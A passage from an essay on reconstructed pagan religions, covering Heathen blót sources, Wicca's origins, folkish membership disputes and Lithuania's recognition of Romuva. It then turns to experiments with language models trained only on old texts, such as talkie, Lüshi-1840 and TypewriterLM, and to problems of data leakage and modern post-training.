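Only the drinking and toasting are described by a medieval writer. Von Schnurbein thinks that even these probably reached modern Heathens through nineteenth-century Romantics, who liked to imagine their ancestors drinking. Snorri's description also doesn't prove that anyone at Lade did what he wrote. In 1985 the philologist Klaus Düwel argued that Snorri assembled the scene partly from Christian models, such as the passage in Exodus where Moses sprinkles the Israelites with the blood of oxen.

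Other parts of the modern rite rest on inference. Tacitus reported in AD 98 that the Germans worshipped in groves, and some Scandinavian place names combine a god's name with the word for a grove, so meeting outdoors is a reasonable guess. The modern calendar has weaker support. Snorri mentions three yearly sacrifices, at the start of winter, at midwinter and in summer, but many Heathens hold four main feasts, at the solstices and equinoxes, as Wiccans do.

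The American writer Stephen Flowers, under the pen name Edred Thorsson, invented the Hammer ritual in the 1980s, and von Schnurbein notes its definite parallels to Wiccan practice. There is a medieval source for making a hammer sign over a drink, but none for the ritual's turning to the four directions. In Snorri's history, the Christian king Hakon makes the sign of the cross over his horn at a pagan feast, and when the farmers object, an earl covers for him by saying it was the sign of Thor's hammer.

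Heathens have mostly left blood out of their rites, though it takes up much of Snorri's description and has the best archaeological support. At Hofstaðir in northern Iceland, excavators found the skulls of more than twenty cattle that had been struck between the eyes and beheaded, apparently to make the blood spray. A few Heathens told von Schnurbein that they use blood from a butcher in private rites. According to Antarctica Journal's *New Temple for Norse Gods in Iceland*, Icelandic worshippers have said that sacrificing animals would be "too much trouble".

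By the practice test, Heathens can hold a feast that works for the people who attend it, but nobody can tell how closely it resembles one at Lade. If Snorri had described bowls of milk, they would probably pass around milk. Their rite depends mainly on what Snorri wrote in the thirteenth century, and on tenth-century practice only through him.

The form of a reconstructed religion depends partly on the present. Many Heathens told von Schnurbein they were glad the sources were so thin, since this left them free to design rites to suit themselves. Forn Siðr, a Danish group, had to make its rituals more definite because officials rejected its first application for state recognition, finding the rituals unclear, especially those for weddings.

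### What Freyja likes

In *Modern Paganism in World Cultures* (2005), Michael Strmiska, who studies and practises paganism, placed modern pagans on a scale. At one end are reconstructionists, who stay as close as they can to one people's old religion. At the other are eclectics, who combine gods and rites from several cultures and add whatever seems to work. Strmiska put most Heathens towards the reconstructionist end and most Wiccans towards the eclectic end. A scale works better than two separate categories because even reconstructionists have to fill gaps in rites such as the blót, for which they have only a few pages of description.

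Heathens use the term *unverified personal gnosis* (UPG) for a belief about the gods that someone has reached through a dream, a vision or a feeling and can't support from the sources. For example, a woman might leave strawberries out for Freyja and become convinced that the goddess likes them. In a reconstructionist group, she may keep doing this and tell the others about it, but she should call the belief her UPG and not tell newcomers that the Norse offered strawberries.

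Hunayn did the same for Galen's readers when he opened a note with "Hunayn said". This practice lets a group add to its religion without falsifying the record. Some Heathens go further and give a belief more weight if several people have arrived at it separately. That is risky because people who have read the same novels and websites will have many of the same dreams. A vision would be more convincing if it included a detail that scholars later found in a source the person couldn't have seen.

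The Austrian occultist Guido List presented his own ideas as ancient pagan wisdom, so his readers couldn't separate them from the Norse ones. They could have done so if he had called his system a vision. In 1908 he published an alphabet of eighteen runes, which he claimed to have recovered by intuition. Real inscriptions use rows of twenty-four or sixteen, but List wanted one rune for each of the eighteen spells that Odin lists in an Eddic poem. He taught that secret brotherhoods had handed down the runes' wisdom since pagan times, and that it belonged to people of pure Aryan blood. Later occultists tried to keep the runes and drop the racial theory.

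### Interviews and head counts

Von Schnurbein first met Germanic pagans as a student in the 1980s. In 1986 she attended a weekend gathering in a German castle, where a woman stood before an altar with runes and Easter eggs on it and told the audience how to breed blond, blue-eyed children. She wrote critical books about the movement and returned in 2010 to see how it had changed. She conducted 25 unstructured interviews, most of them in person, with leaders and prominent members in seven countries, and attended events held by a few German and Danish groups.

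Her new interviewees firmly denied any connection to the far right. She found this partly true, but she thinks their ideas about what she wanted to hear influenced their answers. Some had read her earlier books, and a few had used them to drive racists out of their groups. Leaders are also likely to have tidier opinions than ordinary members. René Gründer, who interviewed German Heathens for a separate study, found that individuals' beliefs differed strikingly from what their groups published.

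She reports that when people hold a blót, they give little thought to where its parts come from. The sources matter more when groups argue with one another or explain themselves to outsiders.

Surveys cover more people than fieldwork, but in less detail. For *Voices from the Pagan Census* (2003), the sociologists Helen Berger, Evan Leach and Leigh Shaffer distributed a questionnaire through pagan magazines, festivals and networks in the United States, and more than two thousand people returned it in the mid-1990s. About half said they practised alone. The true share could well be higher, because there is no list of American pagans from which to draw a random sample, and people who practise alone are the hardest to reach. In 2013 Karl Seigfried, a Heathen writer, ran an online count that drew 16,700 responses from 98 countries. He asked only where people lived, and the count missed anyone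 who never saw the website.

Iceland has much better numbers, because the state keeps a register. A group around the poet Sveinbjörn Beinteinsson formed Ásatrúarfélagið, the country's largest Heathen organisation, which won recognition in 1972–73. It began with fewer than a hundred members, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Asatru Timeline*. In the official statistics for 1 January 2026 it had 6,158, or 1.56 percent of the population. *Skráðum félögum í Nýju Avalon fjölgaði um 575 prósent* (Olgeirsson, 2026) gives a slightly different count, taken from the national registry, of 6,282 on 1 June 2026, only twelve more than six months earlier.

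These figures count registrations, and people register for various reasons. Statistics Iceland's *Populations by religious and life stance organizations 1998-2026* (2026) explains that the government pays each recognised organisation a fee for every member aged sixteen or over. In the mid-2010s, a group devoted to the gods of ancient Mesopotamia, since dissolved, promised to give this money back to its members, and more than three thousand Icelanders joined. Presumably few of them believed in those gods. Ásatrúarfélagið offers no refund, so its members are probably more serious, but the register doesn't record how many have ever attended a blót.

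### Margaret Murray's witches

Heathens admit that their tradition was interrupted, but Wiccans at first claimed that theirs had survived. Gerald Gardner, a retired English customs official, announced in *Witchcraft Today* (1954) that he had joined a surviving coven of witches, whose religion was far older than Christianity. Margaret Murray, an Egyptologist, wrote the book's introduction. In *The Witch-Cult in Western Europe* (1921), she had argued that the people whom courts condemned as witches in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had belonged to an organised pagan religion, with covens of thirteen and a horned god. If she was right, their descendants might have kept practising it in secret, which would make Gardner's story plausible.

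Murray's evidence was unreliable. In *Europe's Inner Demons* (1975), the historian Norman Cohn compared her quotations with the trial records and found that she had left out the impossible parts, such as women confessing to flying or turning into animals, so her readers saw only sensible accounts of meetings. Many of the confessions also came from people under torture or pressure, answering questions from judges who already had a fixed idea of what witches did.

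Ronald Hutton's *The Triumph of the Moon* (1999) traced the parts of Gardner's religion to Romantic poetry, Victorian folklore studies, Freemasonry and ceremonial magic, including that of the occultist Aleister Crowley. Hutton found no sign of an organised pagan religion that had survived the Middle Ages. Gardner may well have met witches in the New Forest in 1939, as his biographer Philip Heselton argues, but their coven seems to have been quite recent.

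Carlo Ginzburg thought Murray's thesis contained a kernel of truth, since old beliefs about fertility did lie behind some of the witch trials. He studied peasants in north-eastern Italy who told the Inquisition that they left their bodies at night to fight witches for the harvest, armed with stalks of fennel. But these peasants described visions rather than actual meetings, and considered themselves good Christians.

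Many Wiccans had given up the claim that their religion was ancient before Hutton wrote. Margot Adler, a journalist and Wiccan priestess, reported in *Drawing Down the Moon* (1979) that most of the witches she met now took the ancient religion as a metaphor. Gardner's own high priestess, Doreen Valiente, had recognised Crowley's words in the rituals and rewritten much of the liturgy herself. These people knew that they had, in Hobsbawm's terms, an invented tradition, but they went on casting circles. The invention mattered less than one might expect because they valued the rite and what it did for them.

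The content test hardly applies to Wicca, because without the witch cult Murray described, Wiccans have no particular body of ancestral teaching to get right. Their lineage is real but short. Many can trace their line of initiators back to Gardner in the 1950s, which is the kind of living chain Jason wanted for folk tales. Some Heathens look down on Wicca as a fiction, though many of them hold their own rites in a circle and hallow the four directions.

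### Whose ancestors?

Heathens quarrel most bitterly about who may join. "Folkish" groups hold that the religion belongs to people of northern European descent, while "universalist" groups admit anyone who wants to honour the gods. The best-known folkish group is the Asatru Folk Assembly in the United States. Head Topics' *Asatru Folk Assembly Opens Fifth Ohio Location Amidst White Supremacy Accusations* reports that the group bought a former church in Austintown, Ohio, in 2025 (apparently its fifth such building anywhere, not its fifth in Ohio). The group says on its website that Asatru would cease to exist if the "Ethnic European Folk" did, by which it means white people. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists, lists the Assembly as a hate group.

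Nobody alive has the standing to decide who may take part in Norse religion. The one respectable folkish argument for turning people away is that many small peoples pass on their religion by descent, and few outsiders object when a Native American nation closes a ceremony to visitors. But such a nation has living members who learned the ceremony from their elders and can decide who takes part, as the Miami could recognise Baldwin as one of their own. Members of a folkish group learned the religion by reading, as did the people they turn away.

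A test of descent also wouldn't exclude the people the folkish want to exclude. A person's family tree has 2ⁿ places *n* generations back. Thirty-three generations back, or roughly a thousand years ago, it has about 8.6 billion places, many times the number of people then alive, so the same ancestors must each fill many of them. The geneticists Peter Ralph and Graham Coop, who compared the genomes of 2,257 Europeans in 2013, concluded that even people from opposite ends of Europe should share millions of ancestors from the past thousand years. A Sicilian almost certainly descends from someone who sacrificed to Thor. So do most Black Americans, since most have some European ancestors, and a rule that was really about descent would admit them. Anyone defending such a rule would also have to explain why blood should carry the religion of the year 900 when nearly all the ancestors since then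 were Christians.

Von Schnurbein distinguishes a third current, groups that openly base religion on race, and says that these lost ground in the 1990s and 2000s. She thinks most Heathens, including those who reject any racial test, still assume that a religion grows out of a particular culture and landscape. She traces that idea to the German Romantics, and to the nationalists who made it into a doctrine of race around 1900. She may be too hard on the Heathens who reject a racial test, since someone can think that a religion grew up in Norway without thinking that only Norwegians can take it up.

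Both sides quote the *Eddas*. In 2016, many Heathen organisations signed a statement cutting ties with the Asatru Folk Assembly. They named it Declaration 127, after a stanza that advises the listener to speak out against evil and give his enemies no peace. Universalists also often point out that Odin's mother was a giantess. These are good debating points, but the poets probably did not have membership rules in mind.

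### What a parliament can settle

Some pagans have asked the state to recognise them because they have no forebears who could. Romuva, a Lithuanian movement, rebuilds the religion of the Balts. Lithuania's grand duke accepted baptism in 1386, later than any other ruler in Europe. According to Euronews (2021), attempts to restore the old faith began in the late nineteenth century. Romuva's followers draw heavily on songs and customs that collectors recorded from villagers, so they depend less on old books than Heathens do.

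The movement's name, however, comes from a book written in 1326 by Peter of Dusburg, a priest of the Teutonic Order, which had conquered the pagan Prussians. Dusburg wrote that the Prussians had a holy place called Romow, where a priest called the Criwe lived, and that the Baltic peoples obeyed him as Christians obeyed the pope. Historians suspect that Dusburg exaggerated or made up this account. Romuva's leader today has the title of *krivis*, so if Dusburg did make it up, the movement's highest office comes from the Teutonic Order.

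Lithuanian law sorts religious communities into three tiers. The highest is for "traditional" communities such as the Catholic Church, and the middle is for those that parliament recognises. According to The Lithuania Tribune, a community qualifies for recognition as part of the country's historical, spiritual and social heritage if society supports it and its teachings don't conflict with law or morality. About 5,100 people gave the ancient Baltic faith as their religion in the 2011 census.

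Lithuania's parliament refused to recognise Romuva in 2019. The Wild Hunt's *Lithuanian Parliament rejects recognition of Romuva* (2019) reports that hours before the vote, Archbishop Gintaras Grušas sent a letter calling the term "ancient Baltic religious community" historically meaningless and therefore misleading. In *Ancient Baltic Religious Association Romuva v. Lithuania* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the refusal was religious discrimination and that Romuva had had no effective way to challenge it. According to Law and Pluralism's summary, *Ancient Baltic Religious Association Romuva v. Lithuania* (2021), the court reasoned that the nature of the faith could not justify treating Romuva differently from similar associations, and that the members of parliament who voted against recognition had not been neutral.

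The court did not decide whether the archbishop had his history right, and it didn't need to, because a state that must be neutral between religions can't refuse one for being new or for being wrong about its age. Paulius Saudargas, a conservative member of parliament, also objected that Romuva was "more of an ethnocultural phenomenon than a religious community". But von Schnurbein notes that pre-Christian Europeans had no separate word for religion and didn't distinguish it from their other customs, so by Saudargas's standard the ancient Balts might not have had a religion either.

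Parliament again refused to recognise Romuva in September 2023, with 48 members in favour, 31 against and 30 abstaining. It granted recognition on 12 December 2024 by 64 votes to 8, with ten abstentions (Skėrytė, *Neo-pagans granted state recognition in Lithuania*, 2024). Recognition exempted Romuva from land tax, gave its priests social insurance and gave its marriages legal standing, but did not grant it the separate status of a "traditional" religion. *After years of struggle, Lithuania recognizes the Romuva religion* (The Wild Hunt, 2024) says that Romuva wants that status too, because its members believe they are continuing the ancient tradition, but that the criteria for it are much less clear.

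The Greek authorities avoided the question of history almost completely. In Greece a "known religion" is one with at least one valid permit for a place of worship, according to the US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom*. In 2017 the education ministry gave followers of the Hellenic religion, who worship the Olympian gods, such a permit for a site in Athens. In The Wild Hunt's *Greek Paganism legally recognized as 'known religion' in Greece* (2017), Vlassis Rassias, general secretary of the Supreme Council of Ethnikoi Hellenes, said the next step was recognition of the council itself as a religious legal entity under a 2014 law. The Greek Ministry of Education's *Law 5224/2025* (2025), which revised the rules for places of worship, conferred that separate status on the Church of Sweden in Greece and the Bektashi-Alevi Muslims of Thrace. The council has estimated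 that about 2,000 Greeks practise the Hellenic religion.

These Greeks could make a far better case on content than any Heathen, because ancient towns carved their calendars of sacrifice in stone. One from Erchia, near Athens, lists which animal each god received, on what day, at which altar and at what price, and it often adds that people must not take the meat away. The permit did not depend on the survival of these inscriptions. A permit, a tax exemption or a place on a register gives a group time to marry its members, bury them and raise children in the religion. In a century it may have a practice handed down through generations without a break, though starting only with the revivers.

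### Law above the gods

For pagans, commitment is the hardest test to interpret, because the old religion seems to have had no creed and they have abandoned its most demanding duty, killing their own livestock. The British group that became the Odinic Rite drew up nine "noble virtues" in the 1970s, including courage, honour and perseverance. Few people of any religion would disagree with these virtues, which are about as vague as the "loyalty" and "playing the game" that Hobsbawm thought typical of invented tradition. Not all Heathens feel bound to believe the myths, either. Hilmar Örn Hilmarsson, the high priest of Ásatrúarfélagið, reads them as metaphor, and told a reporter he doubted that anyone believed in "a one-eyed man who is riding about on a horse with eight feet".

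In March 2026 the association's priests condemned remarks about gay people by the chancellor of the Catholic Church in Iceland. Þórarinsson (2026), in *Segir hvorki Jesú, Múhameð né Þór hafna yfir lög*, reports that one priestess, Jóhanna Harðardóttir, said the law of the land and common morality stand higher than any religion, whether its representative is Jesus, Muhammad or Thor. The priests' statement also quoted an old Norse legal maxim, that the land shall be built with law, although her view sounds thoroughly modern and odd for a priestess of Thor.

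An older precedent comes from Iceland in about 1000, when pagans and Christians were close to war and left the decision to Thorgeir, a pagan who recited the law at the assembly. He ruled that everyone should accept baptism but could still sacrifice in private, because breaking up the law would also break up the peace. In this account, a pagan leader put the law above his gods. The account comes from Ari Thorgilsson, a Christian priest who wrote it down some 125 years later.

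## Experiments with models trained only on old texts

A Heathen who reads the *Edda* has already grown up in a modern country, and researchers cannot remove the effects of that upbringing to isolate the book's influence. They can come much closer with a historical language model. The model starts as random numbers, so whatever it can later do with language comes from the old texts, the training procedure, or modern material that slipped in. Researchers can also train a second model in the same way on different texts and compare the two. Historians cannot run such a comparison to learn what Averroes would have written if he had read a Greek play.

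Making a modern model forget later material would be cheaper than training a new one only on old texts. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, reviews attempts to do this. One team seemed to erase the Harry Potter books from a model in about an hour of computing, but a later test found that no existing method left a model behaving as if it had never been trained on the material. Instructions don't work reliably either. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that models still recall economic figures even when told to respect a cutoff date.

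### Talkie and its twin

The largest historical model with published results is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation.

On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so a model can apparently learn these abilities as well from old print as from the web.

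The twin is a good but imperfect control. Its text was digital from the start, while talkie's came from scanned pages full of errors, and the two collections cover different subjects. Levine and colleagues suspect that these differences explain much of the remaining gap. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff date alone.

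The programming test comes closest to the practice test, since it required something nobody before 1931 had done. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, and allowed them a hundred attempts at each new one. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a hundred attempts can also produce a one-character change by luck.

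### Surprised by the twentieth century

If a model's training text really stops at its cutoff, the model should be worse at predicting descriptions of later events than of earlier ones. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

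*A Language Model from 1913* repeats the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. For talkie's base model, the figure rose from 1.138 bits per letter before the cutoff to 1.605 after it. Over a description of a hundred letters, the difference is about 47 bits, which means talkie gave a typical later event roughly a hundred-trillionth of the probability it gave a typical earlier one. TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, has 7.24 billion parameters and showed a similar rise, from 1.235 to 1.604. The figure for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the same three centuries.

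Part of this rise comes from unfamiliar words rather than missing facts, as in a sentence about a satellite launch. Low surprise also doesn't show that a model can describe an event, so the researchers asked each model about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question. The chat version of talkie passed for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 6.2 percent. Without the year requirement, the figures rose to 53.3 and 20.3 percent.

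The content test results would be poor for a history exam. But Wikipedia's editors chose the events, and the researchers kept only the questions that a modern model, Gemini, had answered correctly. The test therefore measures what the old texts contain about things people remember now, and would leave out, for example, a bank failure that was widely reported in 1890 but has since been forgotten.

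Modern tests also favour models trained on modern English. In HellaSwag, a standard test, a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. When the researchers had Claude rewrite some of the questions in the style of about 1800, so that "baking cookies" became "baking biscuits at the hearth", TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. Qwen was still well ahead, so the language of the test explains only part of the difference. The rewritten questions are also a modern model's imitation of old prose.

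### One more shelf of court records

Lüshi-1840 is a smaller model of classical Chinese, with 983 million parameters. Alex Liu trained it on 12,262 books, or 1.28 billion characters, which he had selected as written before 1840. To test it he used annals of the Qing dynasty that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrate events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Some passages are harder to predict than others for any model, so he divided Lüshi-1840's bits per character by those of a modern model. The result was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, a rise by a factor of

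1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38.

Four other modern models showed almost no rise when he compared them in the same way.

Liu's most useful experiment used smaller models with 294 million parameters each. One was trained only on the texts selected for the 1840 cutoff. Another was trained on the same texts plus the court records of the later Qing emperors and 113 other late books, which added 2.7 percent to the corpus. With the additions, the factor fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models stayed within about 2 percent of each other for every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s and began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

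Historians can usually only guess how a tradition would differ if its forebears had acted differently. Liu tested this with a language model by adding records to the training corpus and training again, and found a difference only in the decades the new records covered. However, the experiment can't show what the model trained on the larger corpus learned about those decades. The compilers of the annals drew heavily on the same court records, so the model may have learned the records' wording without learning much about the events. Liu also trained this model only once.

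A test of names gives better evidence of content. Educated Chinese men had a courtesy name as well as a personal one, and Liu had models choose the right courtesy name from four options. For people who died before 1800, Lüshi-1840 was right 82 percent of the time, while a modern model with seven times as many parameters was right 73 percent of the time. For people born in or after 1840, Lüshi-1840 was right 35 percent of the time and the modern model 66 percent. Guessing at random would score 25 percent, but a model can do better without knowing anything about the person, because courtesy names often hint at the personal name.

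### Writing for an editor of 1903

Someone who has inherited a written culture should be able to write in it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions built from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Most of the questions specify who is supposed to be answering. One question is how important the British politician Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to a 1922 book by the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu. Basu credited Indians and pointed out that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer, taken from an official report under British rule, is that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive.

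For models whose probabilities they could inspect, Underwood and colleagues checked whether the authentic answer got a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie's base model scored highest. It chose correctly on 39.5 percent of the questions about missing phrases and sentences, against 18.2 percent for its web-trained twin. It scored 24.9 percent against 13.6 on questions that call for a passage of period writing, and 44.0 against 34.1 on knowledge and inference. Part of this lead comes from style. Modern language models wrote many of the wrong answers, and a model trained on the web tends to assign their prose a higher probability than a Victorian's. Style matters less in the short answers to the knowledge and inference questions, so talkie's ten-point lead there is better evidence that it retained content.

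The order reversed when the models had to write their own answers. Claude, a modern model, compared their answers with authentic answers and with wrong ones, and separate programs tested whether the style resembled that of a human writer of the time.

| Model | Missing phrases and sentences | Period writing | Knowledge and inference | Resemblance to human prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
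| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, retrained on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 23.7 |

Authentic answers score an average of 90 on period writing, so even the best models fall well short. According to Underwood and colleagues, each ten-point difference on the scale adds about five percentage points to the chance that a human reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. If that holds for a gap as wide as the one between Astra and talkie, readers would prefer Astra's answers only about 69 percent of the time.

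Astra can usually match a target date to within about four years, but it exaggerates the period's style. Characters in its nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and its women are exaggeratedly pious. Talkie's chat version tends to sound about thirteen years too late, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades.

Underwood and colleagues suggest that hindsight may help a model write convincingly about the past. They cite Gadamer, who thought that historical understanding brings two worlds together rather than recovering one of them uncontaminated. Valla's success with the Donation of Constantine fits this, since he could compare the Latin of several centuries. But the table doesn't show that hindsight was the cause, because Astra and GPT-5.6 are commercial models that had far more elaborate training and can reason at length before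 answering. When the models are closer in scale, old text seems to help. The chat version of talkie beat Qwen2.5, a modern model with more than five times as many parameters, by 32.9 to 20.2 on period writing, though Qwen did much better on knowledge.

### Proust in the Polish archive

All of these experiments assume that their training texts are as old as they are supposed to be. This assumption failed in the first version of Lüshi-1840. Most of the Chinese books had no dates, so Liu assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corpus in effect ended in 1644, with twentieth-century writing scattered through it. When Liu gave the model the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, the model continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

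Liu then had Claude classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters. After the repair, the model no longer continued the list correctly. A later search still found at least four books that were probably too late, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. None of Liu's tests of the model would have revealed this material, so a historical model can pass every test of its cutoff and still have been trained on some later text.

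Library catalogues don't reliably identify modern texts. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Szymon Kocur checked some of his Polish texts against the Internet Archive's records and found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions and 27 uploads with no statement of rights. The date field had flagged none of them. A separate check after training found eleven volumes of Proust, in a translation from the late 1930s, in a corpus that was supposed to end in 1918. Searching the text for late dates can also wrongly flag old works. One encyclopedia mentions 1989 because a scanning program misread 1289, and a newspaper from 1908 might mention 1968 because a loan ran until then.

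TypewriterLM could give 1918 as the founding date of Czechoslovakia because its makers had dated serials by their first issue, and so included later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Outsiders can't easily look for more examples because, as the developer Simon Willison noted, Talkie's training text wasn't released with the model. Levine has promised to try to share the text, or at least the scripts for rebuilding it.

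Such leaks do little damage to the results on surprise, because text about later events lowers a model's surprise at them, so the true rise should be, if anything, larger than the measured one. Leaks are a much bigger problem for claims of foresight. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that talkie's answer described a second world war as unlikely but listed China and Japan among the possible flashpoints. A well-read person in 1930 could have given the same answer. But if the training text included even a few pages about the 1940s, the idea might have come from those, and nothing in the answer shows whether it did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, and that experiment would have the same problem.

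Scanning errors do a different kind of damage. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned the Emerald City into the "Emerald Cit4", in a sentence where half the words were unreadable. Levine and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of computation, training on such text gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer scanning programs built on modern AI make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Hunayn dealt with a bad manuscript by finding another copy, but Kocur judged 45 percent of the passages in his sample impossible to correct. These losses make it risky to blame a historical model's weaknesses on the culture it learned from, since talkie, for example, might do badly at science because of poor scans rather than the science of 1930.

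### A schoolmaster named Claude

Levine and colleagues tried to teach talkie to converse using period texts. They first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they trained it on Claude's judgements of its answers to new prompts, and Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between it and a larger Claude model. Levine and colleagues admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After the process, a smaller version answered in the style of an internet list.

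A modern judge probably can't supply many facts by choosing between answers. Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a million choices could carry at most 125,000 bytes, about as much as a novella and tiny compared with 260 billion tokens. But teaching a manner, such as being brief, cheerful or even-handed, takes few bits. The limit also doesn't apply to the conversations, which contained whole sentences by Claude.

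The rule for TypewriterLM's example answers was stricter. They could use only words from a particular passage published before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "thou". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but Claude still wrote the first thousand questions, and modern models helped decide which question-and-answer pairs were good enough. The examples therefore still partly reflect modern ideas of what makes a question sensible or an answer helpful.

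Post-training had opposite effects on talkie in two tests. Its strict score for recalling events rose from 2.9 to 34.5 percent, presumably in large part because a base model often continues a question instead of answering it. *Chronologic* tested whether the model gave authentic answers the highest probability on knowledge and inference questions, and its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 25.1 percent. The base model is therefore better evidence of what the old texts alone can produce. Any result from the chat version, including its recall of events, free writing and apparent opinions, reflects both the old texts and a modern teacher, as al-Farabi's logic reflected both Aristotle and Yuhanna ibn Haylan.

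### A language from one book

Another group of experiments gives a modern model a book about a language that barely appeared in its training data. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 2023. They chose Kalamang, an Indonesian island language with fewer than two hundred speakers and almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations. The model gets these in its prompt and has to translate new sentences.

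Researchers score the translations with ChrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference version. The best model in the original experiment scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while a person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 57.0. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1 with a prompt large enough to hold the whole grammar.

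This looked like a practice being learned from a book, without a teacher. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) is more cautious and puts "read" and "understood" in quotation marks when it discusses what the model might have done with the grammar. Seth Aycock and colleagues re-examined the test in 2025, and their results justified this doubt. According to *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), they found that models made little use of the grammar's explanations and relied on its translated examples.

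The models learned more from examples than from rules, which fits Polanyi's view of how skills are learned. But the examples were also written down, so the result doesn't favour teachers over texts. It suggests that language models, at least, learn more of a practice from a book that contains many examples of it as well as a description. Modern Heathens have plenty of myths but hardly any examples of worship, while the revivers of Hebrew had thousands of pages of Hebrew.

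Newer experiments try to get more out of the grammar. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* uses rewards to train a model to make better use of such mixed materials. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) has a model generate practice sentences from grammar books of Kalamang, Tuatschin and Mandan, and trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on them in 32 arrangements for each language. As a control, it also trains Gemini on only the authentic sentences in each book. This matters after Aycock's finding, because generated sentences are useful only if they teach something that the book's own examples don't. According to the study, its Kalamang scores aren't comparable with earlier ones because it tests on different sentences.

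We can learn less about inheritance from these experiments than from talkie. Gemini had already been trained on English and many other languages before it was given Kalamang, much as Ben-Yehuda already had a mother tongue when he learned to speak Hebrew. The linguist Eline Visser, who wrote the grammar, had learned about Kalamang from its speakers and could ask them when she was unsure, whereas the linguists who reconstructed Myaamia had no speakers to ask. ChrF also doesn't measure whether a speaker would accept a sentence, so *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, a study of Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, had native speakers judge fluency and accuracy.

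### The married woman with a job

The tests so far cover content and the parts of practice that consist of writing. Lineage and commitment are harder to test. Liu could show that a model's predictions depended on particular court records, which is a real link to the people who wrote them. But no score can establish whether it is the right kind of link, and nobody from the Qing court is alive to accept or reject the model as an heir.

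Experiments with moral opinions seem to come closer to commitment. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model, and predict how it would complete sentences. One sentence began with a married woman taking a paying job when her husband could already support the household. Participants had to guess whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and why. The researchers had sampled many completions of each sentence in advance, discarded the incoherent ones, and favoured the most common position.

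These frequencies show which verdicts the training makes likely. A person who feels bound by a rule keeps to it even when breaking it would be easier or more rewarding, as the Latin poet does when she gives up her best joke. It's hard to see how to test whether talkie would do the same. The base model will continue either a sermon or a parody of one, depending on which it is given. The chat version might hold to a position more steadily, but it would have learned to do so from rewards that Claude assigned. A further question is whether a model's words refer to anything, and so whether it has a position to hold.

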